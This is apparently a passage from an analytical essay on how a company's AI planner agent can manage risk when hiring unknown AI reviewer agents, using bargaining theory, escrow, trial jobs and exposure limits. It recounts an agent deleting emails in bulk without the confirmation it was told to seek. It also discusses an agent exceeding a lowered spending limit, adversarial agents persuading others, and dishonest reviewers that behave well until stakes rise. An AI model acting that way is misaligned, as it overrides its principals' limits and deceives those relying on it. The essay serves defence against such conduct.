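In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) accepts that uncertainty is necessary for such wars but denies that it is sufficient. In the example above, the same $30 offer leads to peace three times out of four. An observer who knows only what the first state knows can't tell when it will lead to war, so the theory explains why wars occur but can't predict a particular one.

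Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects that private information often explains long wars poorly, since years of fighting should reveal who is stronger. Powell puts more weight on commitment problems, which Fearon also lists as a cause of war. Even if neither side has secrets, a settlement can fail because one side would later have a reason to break it. The planner has the same problem, since it might know exactly what the reviewer wants and still be unable to rely on a promise not to sell the contract.

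A narrower objection concerns wars that supposedly begin because both sides expect to win. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, prove that such wars can't happen between fully rational states if war requires both to prefer it to a settlement, because a state that saw its opponent choose war would have to reconsider its own optimism. But one state can often start a war by itself, and in the $100 example nobody is overconfident, since the first state knows the odds and takes a calculated risk.

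### Bargaining with a stronger agent

The planner may also be facing a better negotiator without knowing it. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), AI agents haggled over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. The researchers first used the strong model DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as a baseline, then replaced one side with a weaker model.

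| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price | Average price compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 7.6% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

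Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more, while weak sellers got about 9.5% less on average. Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' losses as lower earnings, but the figures are for the sale price. If goods cost a seller 80% of the price, a 14% price cut removes about 70% of its profit. The average sale was above $1.2 million, so houses must dominate these averages. The models are also old, and the gaps between current ones may be larger or smaller.

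Some buyers lost more through their own mistakes than through their opponents' skill. They were told to keep their budget secret unless they had to reveal it, but many disclosed it as soon as the seller asked. Sellers then aimed for that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget about 12% of the time, and even DeepSeek-R1 did so 1.7% of the time. Buyers with generous budgets also bargained less hard, and their average discount was up to nine percentage points smaller than that of buyers with tight budgets.

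A company could therefore set its planner's spending limit below the most it would be willing to pay. The company would lose some worthwhile deals, for the reason Myerson and Satterthwaite give, but the planner would have less to give away.

### Starting small

When the doubt is about the reviewer's conduct instead of the price, the planner can begin with a job too small to do much damage. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the reviewer is honest, and that good work gains the company 4 and bad work loses it 10, as before. Relying on the reviewer at once is worth

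0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6.

The planner could instead offer a trial job with a tenth of the stakes, and hand over the full job only if the trial goes well. If a dishonest reviewer cheats in the trial, this plan is worth

0.6 × (0.4 + 4) − 0.4 × 1 = 2.24.

If a dishonest reviewer behaves well in the trial and cheats on the full job, the plan is worth

0.4 + 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.2.

The value of the trial thus depends on how many dishonest reviewers are patient. If at least 60% of them would wait, the chance that the reviewer is honest after a successful trial is no higher than the break-even level of 71%, and the planner should take its gain of 0.4 and stop.

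Small trials are quite a good way to find incompetent reviewers, because such reviewers make mistakes whatever the stakes. But a dishonest reviewer that expects the stakes to rise tenfold has a strong reason to wait before cheating. The planner can weaken that reason by raising the stakes slowly. Suppose the reviewer values a gain from cheating on the next job at 90% of the same gain today. Ignoring the fees it would earn in the meantime, it benefits from waiting only if the next job is more than about 11% larger.

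At that pace, going from a tenth of the full size to the full size takes 22 jobs. Together they are worth only about as much as eight full-size jobs, so if the reviewer is honest, the company gives up the gains from about 14 full-size jobs. The company also needs to have 22 jobs to offer. The planner can make some jobs small by sending a reviewer one clause of a contract, but others have no small version, because it can't reveal just a tenth of a planned merger.

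### Escrow and the question of who judges

In escrow, a third party holds the fee until the work is done, so neither side has to go first and trust the other to follow through. ERC-8183, a draft standard from February 2026, provides escrow on a blockchain. As Gatta and colleagues describe it, the client deposits the fee, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether the provider gets the money or the client gets it back.

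Like a bond, escrow needs a judge whom both sides trust. A program can check that a data file has arrived or that a ticket is valid. But to judge a summary of a contract, the evaluator has to read the contract at least as well as the reviewer did, which is the ability the planner was trying to buy. Companies still need to develop methods for handling disputes between automated systems, according to *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026).

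Escrow also protects only the fee. If a buyer loses 10 from a bad summary, including a fee of 2, a certain refund reduces the loss to 8 and the break-even probability from 71% to 67%. If the evaluator recognises only one bad summary in five, the average loss is 9.6 and the break-even probability hardly changes. Escrow works much better when the price is most of what the buyer can lose.

### Limits on what can be lost

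A planner that can't raise its confidence above 60% can still make the deal worthwhile by reducing the loss. Solving the break-even condition for *L* gives

*L* < *pG* / (1 − *p*) = 0.6 × 4 / 0.4 = 6.

If the company can limit the damage from a bad reviewer to less than 6, it can use a reviewer it would otherwise have to refuse.

Reid and colleagues suggest several ways to do this. The planner can replace names and other sensitive details with placeholders before it sends a text, while separate software keeps the real values. A thief would then learn only that "Company A" will buy "Company B", and could do little with that information. The planner can also keep a separate working memory for each counterparty, so that it doesn't tell one what it learned from another. A cooling-off period before a transaction becomes final gives people time to cancel it. None of these measures corrects a wrong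 summary, but the company's own agent could reread the two or three clauses where a mistake would do the most harm.

Instructions to an agent are a poor substitute for limits that other software enforces. Stewart Gloster and colleagues recount how Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an agent to confirm before acting on her inbox. The inbox was so large that the agent lost track of the instruction and began deleting emails in bulk. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that has a $20,000 spending limit and negotiates for several days. During the negotiation the company lowers the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked it only at the start and commits to more than the new limit. A payment system that checked the limit at purchase would have refused the payment.

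Reid and colleagues also recommend a written policy on which strangers an agent may deal with, how much it may risk, what checks must come first, and when it must withdraw. Such a policy should limit the company's total exposure to strangers as well as its exposure to each one, because an operator using ten names could otherwise cause a loss of ten times the individual limit.

### Guaranteeing a minimum

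An exposure limit can grow as a counterparty proves useful. Suppose the company is willing to lose 1 on a new reviewer, and the planner never risks more than that plus what the reviewer's good work has gained so far. If a job at a tenth of full size risks 1 and gains 0.4, the next job may risk 1.4. Each job can be 40% larger than the last, so after seven good ones the planner can hand over full-size jobs.

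A dishonest reviewer will probably wait to cheat, because the stakes rise quickly. But no matter when it cheats, the company is at most 1 worse off than before it met the reviewer. In the two-step plan, a reviewer that waited for the full job left the company 9.6 worse off. The new rule also doesn't require an estimate of the reviewer's honesty, which is a great advantage if that estimate would be a guess.

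It requires the planner to notice bad work and to know the most it can lose on a job. It is also hard on honest reviewers, because a single failure uses up the whole allowance. A reviewer that errs on 5% of jobs has about a 30% chance of failing at least once in the first seven. The planner could risk only half the allowance on each job, so that one mistake wouldn't use it all up, but it would then need 17 good jobs to reach full size.

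Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm developed the theory of such rules in 2015 for repeated games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies with stakes of 1, a player who flips a coin breaks even on average against anybody, including an opponent who shows heads 70% of the time. The player who wins when the coins match could gain an average of 0.4 per round from this opponent by always showing heads, but would lose 1 per round once the opponent switched to tails. The opponent may even have favoured heads at first to set this trap.

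Ganzfried and Sandholm proved that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent's habits and keep the guarantee. The opponent must first make a "gift", their term for a mistake that lowers its expected payoff even against the cautious strategy. The player can then risk as much as these gifts were worth. Lucky wins don't add to this amount, because they don't come from the opponent's mistakes. Gifts are impossible in matching pennies, because flipping a coin earns the same on average against every opponent. Any attempt to exploit a habit there puts the guarantee at risk. The planner is in a better position because good work benefits both sides, so even a selfish reviewer has a reason to do some.

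### Treating every stranger as hostile

Reid and colleagues advise treating unknown counterparties as possibly hostile, partly because an agent in an open environment can't tell a misunderstanding from an attack, and partly because training makes language models inclined to cooperate. The researchers cite an experiment in which a single persuasive adversary in a debate among agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

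A company can respond by keeping its agents out of open environments. Reid and colleagues describe two options for a company that does send them in, and these lead to almost opposite designs. One is to lock the agent down, with few tools, a narrow task, fixed procedures, and set formats for its exchanges with others. A locked-down agent can do much less, but it suits routine work such as answering customers' questions or processing claims. A locked-down planner might accept only a form that lists each indemnity clause, the party that pays, and the exact words of the contract. A simple program could then confirm that the quoted words are in the contract, and the planner would ignore anything that looked like an instruction.

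The alternative is a general-purpose agent that follows voluntary standards and looks for others that do the same. It needs trustworthy services to confirm who its counterparties are and whether they follow the standards. Reid and colleagues consider these services immature. Technical standards for agents' credentials exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials the way Let's Encrypt issues free certificates to websites. Even this agent should treat its counterparties as untrusted, so it still needs exposure limits.

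Refusing all strangers on the assumption that they are hostile would be expensive. If 95% of reviewers do good work, relying on them without any precautions is worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 10 = 3.3 per contract, and a company that turns them all away gets nothing. Honest newcomers also lose the work and the chance to build a record. Reid and colleagues ask only that one prepare for a hostile counterparty while dealing with it.

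Preparation has its own costs. Checks and confirmations slow down every job, and a contract full of placeholders is harder to summarise well. Suppose the precautions cost 0.5 per contract and reduce the loss from a bad reviewer from 10 to 2. With a reviewer that the planner trusts 60%, they turn an expected loss of 1.6 into a gain of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.1. With one that it trusts 95%, they reduce the gain slightly, from 3.3 to 3.2. They are worth their cost only if

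(1 − *p*) × 8 > 0.5,

that is, if *p* is below about 94%. For small, routine contracts, the planner can therefore relax once it has tested a reviewer well. If a bad reviewer could cost the company 100, and the same precautions reduced that to 20, they would be worth keeping until the planner was more than 99.4% sure. By the earlier reckoning, it would take about 500 clean challenges to support that much confidence.
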